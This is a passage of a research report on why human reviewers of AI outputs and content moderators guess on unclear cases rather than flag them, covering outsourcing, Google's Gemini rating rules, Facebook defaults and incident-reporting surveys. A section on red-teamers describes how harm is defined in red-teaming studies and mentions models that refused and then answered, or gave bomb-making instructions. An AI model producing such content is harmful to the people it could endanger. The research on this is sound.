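| An unclear case | Team chat, second opinion or office hours | A minute to check the policy |
| Disagreement | A reason for discussion | Can count against the moderator |

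FanBase's moderators had more time, better pay and colleagues with the power to change the rules. Many also felt a personal duty to prevent violence, because extremists had once used the platform to plan an attack. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most. The interviewees also still worked at FanBase and may have described the team at its best.

FanBase's growth gives a better clue about informal channels. One moderator joined when the team had about 13 members. Ten of them would sit in a circle, talk for a few minutes and leave with a shared understanding, and "no one has to write anything down". That stopped working with 40 people, and the company set up a formal policy team. Talking was enough to change a rule only while everyone who applied it could be in the room. The client is never in the room in an outsourced project, so even a very small team has to write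 its questions down.

### Red-teamers without a definition

There is little evidence on hired red-teamers. Companies usually keep their red-teaming confidential, and academic teams often do the same until they publish, so researchers rarely get to observe it. *AURA* (2024) interviewed 22 people who work with harmful content, but only seven did red-teaming, and the questions were mostly about tools, coping and collaboration. No study since 2024 seems to have observed hired red-teamers as they decided whether an answer counted as a failure.

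The instructions red-teamers receive offer some indirect evidence. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people. Some instructions never explained what would count as harmful, while others gave detailed criteria for each category. Feffer and colleagues add that organisers may have answered questions in person during some exercises without reporting it. If so, participants had guidance that the published instructions leave out.

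In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the AI company Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined for its red-teamers because it considered the concept too complex and subjective. After each turn of a conversation, they saw two possible replies from the model and chose the more harmful one. Leaving harm undefined makes sense for a client that wants people's own judgments. But without a definition, a red-teamer can't report that a case falls outside it, and her choice doesn't show whether she thought either reply was harmful.

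The red-teamers interpreted "harmful" in different ways. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's data, sorted their prompts into ten topics. Most people had taken the word to mean something racist, violent or illegal. Others had asked harmless questions, such as whether time flows only forward. They may have misunderstood the task, run out of ideas or had a theory about how to confuse the model, but it's impossible to tell which from the prompts alone. Some red-team judgments also need expertise. People who rate answers about nuclear reactors may not know enough to have a real opinion on the danger, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out, but they can still submit a rating.

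The most detailed interviews are with people who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, spoke to 22 of them, including 15 PhD students. They had no vendor supervising them and no hourly target, yet they were often unsure what counted as a successful attack. Two found it hard to say whether a chatbot had broken copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. Another had moved between countries with different cannabis laws and didn't know whether to treat prompts about smoking it as harmful. Some models refused a request and then answered it in the same reply. Others gave bomb-making instructions that were wrong or fictional and would have hurt nobody.

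Many of the researchers relied on an existing definition of harm. Ten reused earlier datasets, which came with their own categories of harm, and some let an automatic classifier decide. They had good reasons. One had organised a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, too many for people to read. Others wanted to compare their results fairly with earlier papers, which is harder after changing what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people rarely challenged these definitions once a dataset had fixed them. Wanting comparable results seems to have discouraged researchers from questioning the definitions, much as a quality score might discourage an annotator from flagging an unclear case.

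One participant did object to how HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, had labelled its copyright items, and he removed 100 of them from his own study. That fixed his results, but unless he also told HarmBench's maintainers, everyone else who downloads it will still get those items with the same labels.

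## What guidelines and outsourcing contracts require

Some reviewers who seem to be guessing are following the client's instructions. Clients often give reviewers written instructions for cases they can't judge, and several of those that have become public amount to "answer anyway". Outsourcing arrangements also limit whom a reviewer can ask. Documents are good evidence of what clients want, but they can't show whether reviewers follow the rules.

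### The Gemini skip rule

Since 2023, Google has paid the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to rate answers from Google's AI models. Raters could at first skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to judge it. In December 2024 they received a new instruction: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the subject. The news site TechCrunch saw the instruction, and Engadget summarised it.

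Raters could now skip a task only if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms. A rater who knew nothing about lisinopril would have to rate the chatbot's advice on the missed doses. This puzzled one contractor, who had thought the point of skipping was to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone ...".

Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change wouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, since raters were judging only the parts they understood. The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new Google benchmark that checks answers against material supplied with the question. It wouldn't detect a wrong dose in a chat without such material.

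The point about format is fair, since a rater needs no medical training to see that an answer is badly organised. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) largely accepted this explanation but doubted that it would reassure everyone. However, rating only part of an answer is hard when the form asks for a single choice. A Guardian article by Varsha Bansal, reprinted by the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, draws on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One described reading a prompt with two answers and choosing the one that fitted the guidelines better. If the answers name different doses, a rater who can't tell which is right still has to pick one, and may pick the better formatted one.

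Inaccurate ratings can lead a company to release the worse of two versions of a model, even if, as Google says, ratings don't directly change its models. Some workers also did more than rate. Rebecca Jackson-Artis told Bansal that she entered information into the model as well, and one day had to enter chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about.

The rule still seemed to be in force nine months later. Bansal described it in September 2025 without mentioning any change, and one rater told her that he got several questions a day he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently been asked to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, not just their format. Nobody appears to have reported since then that Google has withdrawn the rule, but the company could have changed an internal instruction without outsiders noticing.

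### Whether the note works as a flag

The note does count as a flag, because it marks the item as one the rater couldn't fully judge. The new rule improves on skipping in one respect, since a note gives the reason for the doubt and a skip didn't. If someone at Google sorted the notes by subject, the company could learn, for example, that it needed more pharmacists. But the doubtful rating now enters the data, which skipping prevented.

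The published accounts don't mention anyone sorting the notes that Gemini raters add to their ratings, or what happens to a rating with a note. Google's statements describe the ratings but not the notes. If an analyst averages thousands of scores, a score with a note counts as much as any other unless somebody has filtered it out. Raters on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, also had a comments field and didn't know where their comments went. A tick-box that sent the item to a specialist and discarded the rater's accuracy score would be a much better flag than free text.

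Raters also have little time to write notes. One told Bansal that her time limit for each task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words. The instruction to write a note covers only gaps in a rater's knowledge, so a rater who knows the normal dose of lisinopril but finds that two rules conflict isn't told to write anything down.

### Defaults for doubtful cases

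Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, told moderators in a training document to "err on the side of an adult" when they couldn't tell whether the person in a sexual image was a child or an adult. Keller (2022) reports this instruction in *Meta's content moderation allegedly misclassifies some cases of child sexual abuse*, an extract from his New York Times report. The Independent adds that Facebook wrote the document for moderators at Accenture, one of its vendors.

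Facebook sends suspected abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that refers them to law enforcement. If a moderator marks a doubtful image "adult", the center may never receive it. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, defended marking such images "adult" by default as protecting the privacy of people who post sexual images of adults, and Keller attributes the default to fears of wrongly accusing users. MyJoyOnline reports that moderators interviewed for a California Law Review article called the practice "bumping up" and that all of them disagreed with it.

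The company chose the opposite default for adult nudity. In policy meeting minutes published by Facebook (2019), a staff member said, "we always err on the side of assuming the person is a minor". The two defaults can be consistent because mistaking an adult for a child has different consequences in each case. Under the nudity policy, it gives someone protection they don't need, while in an abuse report it could lead the police to investigate an innocent person.

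A moderator who follows a default is applying the guidelines rather than guessing, but her label looks the same as a guess. "Adult" could mean that she was sure or that she had no idea, so Facebook couldn't use these labels to estimate how many children the default had missed. A separate box for "age uncertain" would have let Facebook count the doubtful images without changing the default.

Other defaults are less explicit. Facebook training material that leaked in 2017 encouraged moderators to presume that most violent talk isn't serious, and described people as threatening violence in "generally facetious and unserious ways" (Fortune, 2017). Such presumptions are hard to avoid when moderators have to sort real threats from a huge number of jokes, but they make moderators less likely to ask about an unclear threat.

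Annotation platforms have many smaller defaults. The examples below come from the 210 instruction documents that Miceli and Posada collected.

| Task | Instruction for a doubtful case | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a racial group for a person in a photo | Select "Ambiguous" only if you can't identify the race | A racial group whenever the worker can settle on one |
| Interpreting a search for "apple" | Keep to the common meaning unless there is a compelling reason not to | Usually one meaning |
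| Recording the sex of a face inside a box | Select "Other" if the box contains no face | "Male" or "Female" for every face, however unclear |
| Labelling a laser scan in which stationary objects seem to drift | Cancel the task, without pay | A cancelled task |

The instruction about laser scans says that workers must look round the whole scene before they start labelling, and cancel the task if drift makes an object look at least 0.3 metres larger than it is. Workers earn nothing for finding a faulty scan, so in the payoff model s, the share of the fee that a reviewer keeps when she flags an item, is zero. The client also refuses to pay for labels on a drifting scan. A worker who isn't sure that the drift is large enough to cancel can therefore either give up the fee or risk doing the work unpaid.

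One set of road-labelling instructions contained a conflict worth reporting. The original rule was to label a person sitting on the ground "pedestrian". An update below it changed the label to "pedestrian lying down", but the client left the old rule in place. Most workers would probably follow the update, but a worker who wanted to ask had no way to contact the client.

Many documents also contained threats. In one, the client said it valued each worker's "individual opinion" but also asked for consistent judgments, and warned that it would ban and refuse to pay anyone who gave low-quality answers. Workers might well have kept quiet when they thought their opinion differed from others'.

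### Permission to escalate

Even when guidelines allow escalation, reviewers may not know when to use it. In May 2021 a Colombian news outlet shared a video on Facebook of protesters chanting against the country's president. The chant included a word on Facebook's list of banned slurs, and Facebook removed the post after a human review. The outlet's administrator appealed, and another human review upheld the removal.

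Facebook can leave up a post that breaks its rules if the post is newsworthy enough, but only if the moderators who first review it escalate it to the company's policy team. In the case behind the Oversight Board's *Colombia protests* decision, no moderator escalated the post, and Facebook removed it. The Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, overturned the removal. It noted that Facebook didn't publish its criteria for escalating posts and recommended that the company write clear ones.

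In *Colombian Protest Video*, Meta (2021) replied that it already taught reviewers that they could escalate potentially newsworthy posts, and that it had published the factors its specialists use to assess them. But those factors are for deciding cases after escalation, and reviewers need to know which posts to escalate.

The Colombian video was an easy case under the slur rule. The word was on the list, and the Board agreed that none of the rule's own exceptions applied. To escalate the video, a moderator had to suspect that applying the rule correctly would still lead to the wrong outcome, which is a lot to expect of someone working through a queue. Meta reserved the decision for specialists to reduce bias and subjectivity. That is a good reason to take the final decision away from moderators, but it means Meta relies even more on them to notice which posts might qualify.

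Other cases suggest the problem has continued. In a 2025 decision, the Oversight Board considered a poem posted as a series of images. The reviewer had to judge one image without seeing the others, and the Board thought it virtually impossible to tell from that image that the poem used slurs in a permitted way. The reviewer may not have realised that context was missing, so permission to escalate might not have helped. The Board recommended showing moderators the whole post.

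In December 2025 a woman in Brazil filmed a man holding his clothed genitals beside her on a bus, and an Instagram user posted the video to warn about harassment. Meta removed it after human review, under a rule against sexual photos taken without consent, and rejected the user's appeal. According to the Oversight Board, Meta decided it had been wrong only after the Board took up the case. The Board ruled on this case and a similar one from India, and concluded in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* that reviewers needed greater clarity about posts meant to raise awareness. These cases reached the Board because users appealed, so they can't show how often reviewers miss an exception.

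Guidance can also disappear without anyone in authority noticing. According to The Verge Today, Facebook lost a piece of internal guidance on its dangerous-organisations policy for three years. The company discovered the loss in 2021, when the Board took up a removed post about the imprisonment of the Kurdish militant leader Abdullah Öcalan. If any moderator asked about such posts during those years, the question evidently didn't lead anyone to the missing guidance.

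### How outsourcing blocks questions

Moderators at FanBase could discuss a problem directly with people who wrote the rules. Outsourcing puts other companies between reviewers and those people. According to Outlook Business, GlobalLogic, a Google vendor, later hired some of its Google raters through third-party contractors, who paid them $18 to $22 an hour, while earlier full-time staff had earned $28 to $32. A question from one of these raters might have to go through both the contractor and GlobalLogic before it reached Google.

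*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by the Dutch non-profit SOMO (Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations), maps the vendors that supply five large technology companies. It relies on public sources, so despite its title it is better evidence on bargaining power than on the wording of contracts. Some vendors got between 14 and 48 percent of their revenue from a single client, while the large clients used several vendors and could move work between them.

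In 2024, Google announced that it was ending a contract that brought in about 30 percent of the vendor Appen's revenue. Appen then had to cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 employees. A year earlier, workers on the project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said that it was making its operations more efficient, and the timing doesn't prove that the pay rise was the reason. The pay dispute wasn't about guidelines, but a vendor's managers could easily conclude that causing difficulties for a client puts the contract at risk.

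A vendor paid for each finished item bears the cost of the time its reviewers spend on questions. If the client pays by headcount, the client bears that cost, but the vendor still has to show that its staff are productive. A client could pay for questions as a separate service, but too few contracts are public to tell how many do.

Platform workers often lose pay when they stop to ask a question. Dias (2026) found in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through Appen earned about $0.10 a post and had to finish 40 an hour. At that rate, a four-minute question would have taken as long as checking more than two posts. The German development agency GIZ (2026) reports that many data workers in Asia and Africa have only short-term or tiny contracts and no written terms of employment. A worker on such a short contract may be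 gone before an answer arrives.

Brookings, an American think tank, found that subcontracted data workers often have no clear way to report labour grievances. A firm that has no process for complaints about pay is unlikely to have one for questions about ambiguous labels, which are less urgent.

Confidentiality terms restrict the other ways workers can get help with unclear cases. Workers often don't know who the client is, because vendors advertise projects under nicknames and require a non-disclosure agreement. Dias notes that Appen's terms of use forbid workers to discuss confidential information in groups or chats that Appen doesn't provide. Workers still explain tasks to one another in outside groups, and Dias learned about the Brazilian project by joining some of them. The ban gives workers a good reason to keep clients out of these groups.

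Managers can lack information too. One project at the Buenos Aires firm worried workers because it required them to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents. A manager told Miceli and Posada about having to reassure the workers without revealing much about the client's idea, because the firm had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Knowing a project's purpose often settles an unclear case. A rater who knew whether the client was testing helpfulness or safety would know much better what to do with the lisinopril item.

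Outsourcing does give vendors one reason to put questions in writing. The Buenos Aires firm recorded every change to a client's instructions, partly so that it could show it had done what the client asked if the client was unhappy with the labels. A written answer about an unclear case would protect a vendor in the same way, and pointing this out may be the easiest way to persuade managers to pass questions on.

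### The client's reasons

Clients have sensible reasons for wanting reviewers to follow instructions without much discussion, and the most important is probably consistency. Eva, who managed an annotation firm in Bulgaria, told Miceli and Posada that most problems came from people interpreting the same requirement differently, and fewer from laziness. A machine-learning engineer in Germany gave the client's view: "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." A written default keeps labels consistent because reviewers who don't know someone's age, for example, will all give the same answer. But when the guidelines have a gap, discouraging questions makes labels less consistent.

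Clients also worry about secrecy. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 percent of the vendor Scale AI, Google cut its ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning its strategy and priorities. Guidelines can reveal much about what a company is building, so a client may want reviewers to know as little as possible. This explains why clients withhold information from reviewers, but not why reviewers' questions shouldn't reach the client, which already knows what its own guidelines contain.

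Cost is a better reason to limit skipping. GlobalLogic's generalist raters started at $16 an hour and its "super raters", some with highly specialised knowledge, at $21. If generalists can skip anything technical, the client has to find more specialists and wait for them, which would waste money when the question is about formatting.

Finally, a client may expect individual errors to average out, as Google's phrase "in aggregate" suggests. They do if they are random. Suppose experts would prefer chatbot A's medical answers to chatbot B's 70 percent of the time. If half of the raters are experts and the others guess at random, A wins 60 percent of comparisons. The client still reaches the right conclusion, but needs roughly four times as many ratings to be equally sure.

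But people who don't know the subject rarely choose at random. If B sounds more confident and the non-experts therefore choose A only 20 percent of the time, A's overall share falls to 45 percent. The worse chatbot wins, and collecting more ratings only makes the client more certain of the wrong result. An analyst could correct this by using the notes that GlobalLogic's raters had to add, comparing the ratings that have a note with those that don't.

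### Written rules and spoken ones

The documents are not evidence of whether anyone followed them. Moderators who objected to "bumping up" may sometimes have reported a doubtful image anyway, and GlobalLogic's raters may have left out the notes when time was short. Some raters may have kept skipping technical prompts by claiming that information was missing, which the new rule still accepted as a reason to skip.

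Supervisors' instructions can also override the client's written guidelines. When Jackson-Artis joined GlobalLogic in the autumn of 2024, she heard that quality mattered more than quantity and that she needn't worry about time. Before long, team leaders were asking why a task had taken her an hour. Two months after that, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done", she said. The written guidelines didn't show this pressure, which probably affected her willingness to stop and ask more than any rule about skipping did.

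When two GlobalLogic raters gave different ratings, they held a consensus meeting to resolve the difference. One worker told Bansal that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. The item then had two matching ratings, so the client could not see the disagreement, which was the only sign that the item might be unclear. If both raters had explained how they read the rule, the meeting could have revealed faults in the guidelines.

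Short of time and without adequate guidelines, the Brazilian fact-checkers often asked ChatGPT to help classify posts, according to Dias. Meta is unlikely to have wanted this workaround. Many of the posts concerned complicated subjects such as politics and the floods that had devastated parts of the country. A chatbot nearly always gives an answer, so a worker who might have left a post unresolved could submit a label that looked like everyone else's.

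## Surveys of why people do not report

Researchers have spent decades asking doctors and nurses why they don't report errors, usually by giving them a list of possible reasons. They have asked people who review AI outputs much less often. A 2025 survey of US data workers covered training, time limits and skipped tasks, but its published results don't include how often people guessed.

### What US data workers reported

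*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews. AWU-CWA organises contractors who rate Google's products. Between April and July 2025, the two groups posted their questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, on social media and circulated it through worker networks. Its introduction said that the results would inform policy ideas and support organisations trying to "build worker power". Workers with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to US data workers in general. Partnership on AI's *Appendix 2* describes another study of data workers, whose team decided against recruiting through unions, partly because it doubted that the participants would be representative.

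In the union survey, 87 percent of respondents said they at least occasionally got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, while 13 percent answered "never". Twenty percent got such tasks several times a day, 26 percent several times a week and 37 percent at least once a month. Nearly half therefore got them every week, and such tasks are likely to contain unclear cases. One GlobalLogic rater in Texas had to be 97 percent accurate while working from documents that didn't cover the range of AI responses the job involved.

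Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said the estimate might allow five minutes to check a three-hour video, and anyone who took ten minutes would still be paid for only five.

More than 60 percent of respondents said they sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because they had too little time, and 33 percent did so frequently every week. This is surprising because the payoff model predicts that people under time pressure will guess. But the published figure combines skipping with escalation. Skipping usually saves time and escalating usually takes more, so most of these responses were probably skips, and the client wouldn't have learned from them what was wrong. Some of the same people may also have guessed on other tasks.

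Eighty-six percent of respondents found the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear, and 31 percent had been suspended, usually without pay. (The report calls the second figure "nearly a quarter", so it may contain other errors.) A worker who doesn't know what leads to a suspension can't be sure that asking a question is safe.

### What stops doctors and nurses

Hospital staff use incident reports to record errors, injuries and near misses, which are errors that someone caught before they did any harm. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals. More than 70 percent of the people they invited took part, anonymously. Respondents rated 19 possible reasons for not filing a report, including these:

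| Statement | Doctors who agreed (rank) | Nurses who agreed (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| I never get feedback on what action is taken | 57.7% (1) | 61.8% (1) |
| The form takes too long | 54.2% (2) | 44.1% (4) |
| The incident was too trivial | 51.2% (3) | 41.2% (5) |
| I forget when the ward is busy | 47.3% (4) | 48.1% (3) |
| I don't know whose responsibility it is | 37.9% (5) | 10.8% (19) |
| I see no point in reporting a near miss | 36.0% (6) | 49.0% (2) |
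| Reporting is unlikely to change the system | 28.6% (9) | 29.9% (9) |
| I am worried about litigation | 20.7% (13) | 20.6% (12) |
| I don't want to get into trouble | 10.6% (16) | 18.6% (13) |
| I am worried about disciplinary action | 8.3% (18) | 18.1% (14) |

Lack of feedback ranked first in both professions, but complaining about it isn't quite the same as thinking that reporting is futile. About twice as many people complained of getting no feedback as thought that reports were unlikely to change anything, so some of those who complained evidently believed that reporting did some good. A hospital can also fail to give feedback without that being anyone's reason for not reporting.

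Fear ranked near the bottom of the reasons for not reporting, perhaps because the hospitals' reporting system gave staff legal immunity for what they reported. Evans and colleagues also suspect that some people gave socially acceptable answers in case someone identified them.

Contract nurses were less familiar with the reporting system. Only 57 percent had ever completed a report, compared with 90 percent of permanent nurses, and half didn't know what to do with a completed form. The survey included only 14 contract nurses, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But unfamiliarity is a plausible explanation for it, and many AI reviewers are also contractors who don't stay long. In the union survey, the median time with the current employer was one year.

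A survey in Kuwait ranked the reasons for not reporting in a similar order. Alsaleh, Alsaeed and colleagues (2021), in *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, found that 31.3 percent of 208 doctors, nurses and pharmacists cited a lack of feedback, 30.3 percent cited long or complex forms, and 18.8 percent feared punishment. The paper gives a response rate of 96.7 percent, but this excludes 255 people who refused to take part, some because they had no time. Counting them, 44 percent of the 470 people approached responded. Those who had no time for the questionnaire probably also lack time for incident forms, so the survey may understate how much effort deters reporting.

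### When fear matters more

Fear is more prominent when people have to speak up in person. For *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, Carrillo, Serpa and colleagues (2024) surveyed healthcare trainees, mainly in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 with clinical experience, 37.9 percent had stayed silent at least once in the previous four weeks when they saw a risk to a patient. In the same period, 68.9 percent had prevented a colleague from making a harmful error, so some trainees must have done both. They rated fear of a bad reaction from staff or teachers as the biggest barrier, with 39 percent calling it moderate or complete. They also worried about how to phrase the concern and about speaking in front of the patient.

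A trainee who speaks up may have to correct a senior doctor at the bedside. Filling out a form avoids that conversation, and so does pressing a flag button. Asking a team lead in front of colleagues is more like speaking up at the bedside, so a reviewer might be comfortable flagging a case but avoid asking about it.

Fear also varies between workplaces. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* surveyed cancer-care staff in Saudi Arabia using statements much like those in the South Australian survey. Of the Saudi staff, 60.7 percent didn't want to get into trouble and 59.2 percent worried about legal action, while only 33.6 percent complained of getting no feedback. In *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, the main barriers for Jordanian nurses were disciplinary action, blame and forgetting.

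*Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that fear was the dominant theme. Half of the studies came from Iran, Jordan and Saudi Arabia and only one from Australia, so the review can't show that nurses everywhere are mainly afraid. A vendor would have to ask its own reviewers to find out whether they are afraid.

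### Counting the reasons

Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017) made the largest attempt to sort the reasons people do not report, in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*. They found 748 mentions of barriers in 110 articles and sorted them into nine categories. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, followed by the reporting process with 110.

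The nine categories split up some reasons that belong together. For example, a slow form counts under "process", but a heavy workload counts under "work environment". Regrouping the smaller items under four reasons brings the totals closer together:

| Reason | Items included | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Blame, litigation, judgement, damage to career or relationships | 161 |
| Effort | Workload, time, complexity, poor access to the system | 134 |
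| Not seen as reportable | Minor, common or unpreventable incidents, unclear definitions, errors not recognised | 130 |
| Futility | Little value placed on reporting, no feedback, little learning or response | 98 |

The remaining mentions include missing anonymity, which could count as fear, and not knowing how to report, which could count as effort.

Archer and colleagues call their count crude, and it is more useful as a checklist of reasons than as a ranking. About two-thirds of the articles were questionnaire studies, in which a reason can be mentioned in many articles because researchers often ask about it. The South Australian questionnaire, for example, had several statements about fear and confidentiality but only one about feedback. Archer and colleagues cite that survey as a source for fear of litigation, blame and discussion in meetings, although few of its respondents agreed with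 the statements about litigation or meetings.

It also includes 12 mentions of fear making no difference to reporting and 13 of fear encouraging it. Someone who fears a lawsuit may want a written record that they raised the problem. Similarly, a reviewer who expects a quality checker to overturn her verdict might flag the case if she thinks the flag will count in her favour.

### Cases that nobody thought to report

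People can only report an incident if they recognise it as one. Smit and Peddle cite a Jordanian study in which 47 percent of nurses weren't confident about what counted as a medication error. In a South Korean study, nurses saw near misses as a routine part of the job, and those who had reported some in detail and got no response felt that reporting them was meaningless.

In South Australia, staff most often reported falls, which are sudden and obvious, and least often reported pressure sores, which develop slowly. About 81 percent of doctors thought they should always report giving a patient the wrong treatment, but only 57 percent thought so when a patient didn't get a necessary treatment. An unflagged guess is even less noticeable than a pressure sore, because it looks like any other label and the reviewer never sees what happens next.

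An outside check can measure how many incidents staff failed to recognise, which a survey of staff can't. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, identified harm to hospital patients, then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded it. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff often didn't consider the unrecorded events to be harm, or said that recording them wasn't standard practice. The inspectors mostly blamed narrow definitions of harm.

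Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff saw 46 percent of the missed events as known complications or side effects rather than harm. Another 20 percent were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. Only 8 percent were events that staff conceded they should have captured. Staff gave these explanations about five years after the events, so some may be excuses. But HHS OIG's earlier review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found much the same. Hospitals' systems captured only 14 percent of harm, and administrators' most common explanation was that staff hadn't perceived the other events as reportable.

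If the same is true of AI review, a client that only makes flagging quicker and safer will still miss many unclear cases.

### Why stated reasons can mislead

Most of these surveys rely on people's memories, which Smit and Peddle warn may distort the answers. A nurse might remember one serious error for years, but a reviewer who judges hundreds of items a day is unlikely to remember days later why she ticked "helpful" on one of them. She may give a general opinion about her job instead.

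People may also choose the reason that reflects best on them. They can blame the hospital by saying the form takes too long, but fear of looking stupid is harder to admit, even in an anonymous survey. In Kuwait, 78.8 percent of respondents said they had never been involved in a medication error, although half had at least eight years' experience. Some may have been very careful or lucky, but others had probably forgotten their errors, hadn't noticed them or didn't want to mention them.

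People who are asked what they would do may predict it wrongly. Carrillo and colleagues described a professional who was about to examine a surgical wound with unwashed hands and no gloves. Trainees with clinical experience rated their likelihood of speaking up at 5.4 out of 7, while students without any rated theirs at 5.8. The students may have underestimated how hard it is to correct a superior. The difference is small, though, and most of the inexperienced group were medical students in Mexico, so experience may not be the only cause.

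The main weakness of asking people what kept them from reporting is that they may never have noticed a problem. A rater who applied the first dosage rule to the lisinopril item without noticing the second can't explain why she didn't flag the conflict. She would probably say, sincerely, that she flags unclear cases whenever she meets them. Surveys therefore give too much weight to the reasons of people who noticed a problem, and the remedies those people ask for may not help those who didn't.

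Asking about specific items soon after people finish them would reduce some of these errors. A client could pick a few items from each shift and ask the reviewer whether the guidelines settled them and, if not, what she did. If she says the guidelines were clear on an item where they conflict, the client learns that she missed the conflict, which it could not learn from a list of barriers.

### Which reasons apply to AI review

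The effort of reporting almost certainly deters reviewers of AI outputs from flagging unclear cases. A four-minute form that is a nuisance to a nurse would take up most of the time some reviewers have for an entire task. Reviewers probably also forget, because someone who means to ask about an item later has dozens more to finish first.

The belief that reporting is futile should deter AI reviewers at least as strongly as it deters nurses. A nurse may see her manager every day and can ask what happened to a report, while a reviewer may not know who the client is. But the surveys can't show that feedback would increase reporting, only that people complain when they don't get it. Evans and colleagues used their survey as the baseline for a controlled trial, which is a better way to find out.

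Some of the fears are specific to medicine. Filing an incident report may mean admitting that the reporter or a colleague hurt a patient, with the risk of a lawsuit, professional discipline and guilt. A reviewer makes no such admission by pointing out that two rules conflict, since the fault lies with whoever wrote them. She may still worry about losing work, annoying a client or looking slow.

A rater who flags that she doesn't know a normal dose of lisinopril is admitting that she may be the wrong person for the task, and she might lose that kind of work on a platform where tasks are scarce. Fear of losing work should therefore suppress flags about reviewers' own knowledge more than flags about faulty rules. A client could test this by letting some reviewers flag anonymously and seeing which kind of flag increases more.

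## Traces of guessing in labels and case records

Researchers can search labels and case records for indirect signs of guesses that reviewers have forgotten or never noticed making. Unlike surveys, these sources don't depend on what reviewers remember or are willing to admit.

### What a record can show afterwards

Disagreement is the easiest sign of guessing to find. If two people apply the same guidelines to the same item and reach different verdicts, one of them may have guessed, although one may also have slipped or read more carefully. A contradiction between one person's own judgments is stronger evidence, since she has much the same knowledge and habits both times. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students scored each chatbot answer in a pair from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better of the two. A student's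 choice matched her own scores 60 percent of the time, and in 12 percent of cases she chose the answer she scored lower. Some of these choices must have been close to guesses, but the students may also have judged different things each time, because the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

Disagreement is less useful for identifying unclear items. Dsouza and Kovatchev had two students judge each item and called it ambiguous if the students' answers were far apart. By this measure, about 10 percent of answers were ambiguous when students scored them one at a time, and 13 percent of pairs were when students compared answers. But only about a quarter of the items that looked ambiguous in one format also did in the other. Chance explains some of the mismatch, since only two students judged each item. Still, a manager who checks only disputed items would check a largely different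 set if the format changed.

Reversals on appeal are also limited because somebody has to appeal, and chatbot users never see a rater's verdict. The second reviewer may also repeat the first one's reading, as happened when Facebook upheld its removal of the Colombian protest video. Reversals can therefore reveal some doubtful moderation decisions but almost nothing about ratings of chatbot answers.

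In a re-audit, new reviewers examine the items again and say directly whether each one is clear. This can find unclear cases on which the first reviewers all agreed. It takes much more work than counting disagreements, and it doesn't show whether the first reviewers had doubts.

### Disputes among Reddit moderators

Volunteers moderate most discussions on Reddit, which is divided into communities called subreddits. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators had made conflicting decisions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5 percent of the logged decisions, or about one in seven. The share of comments disputed could be somewhat different, because each disputed comment has at least two logged decisions.

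In many of these disputes, one of the "moderators" was a bot, so the disagreement had nothing to do with guessing. One bot removed a comment containing the words "too entrenched in education" because "tren" matched a filter for transgender topics. The paper's figures conflict. By one count, bots took part in 46 percent of disputes, but by another, 87 percent of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human.

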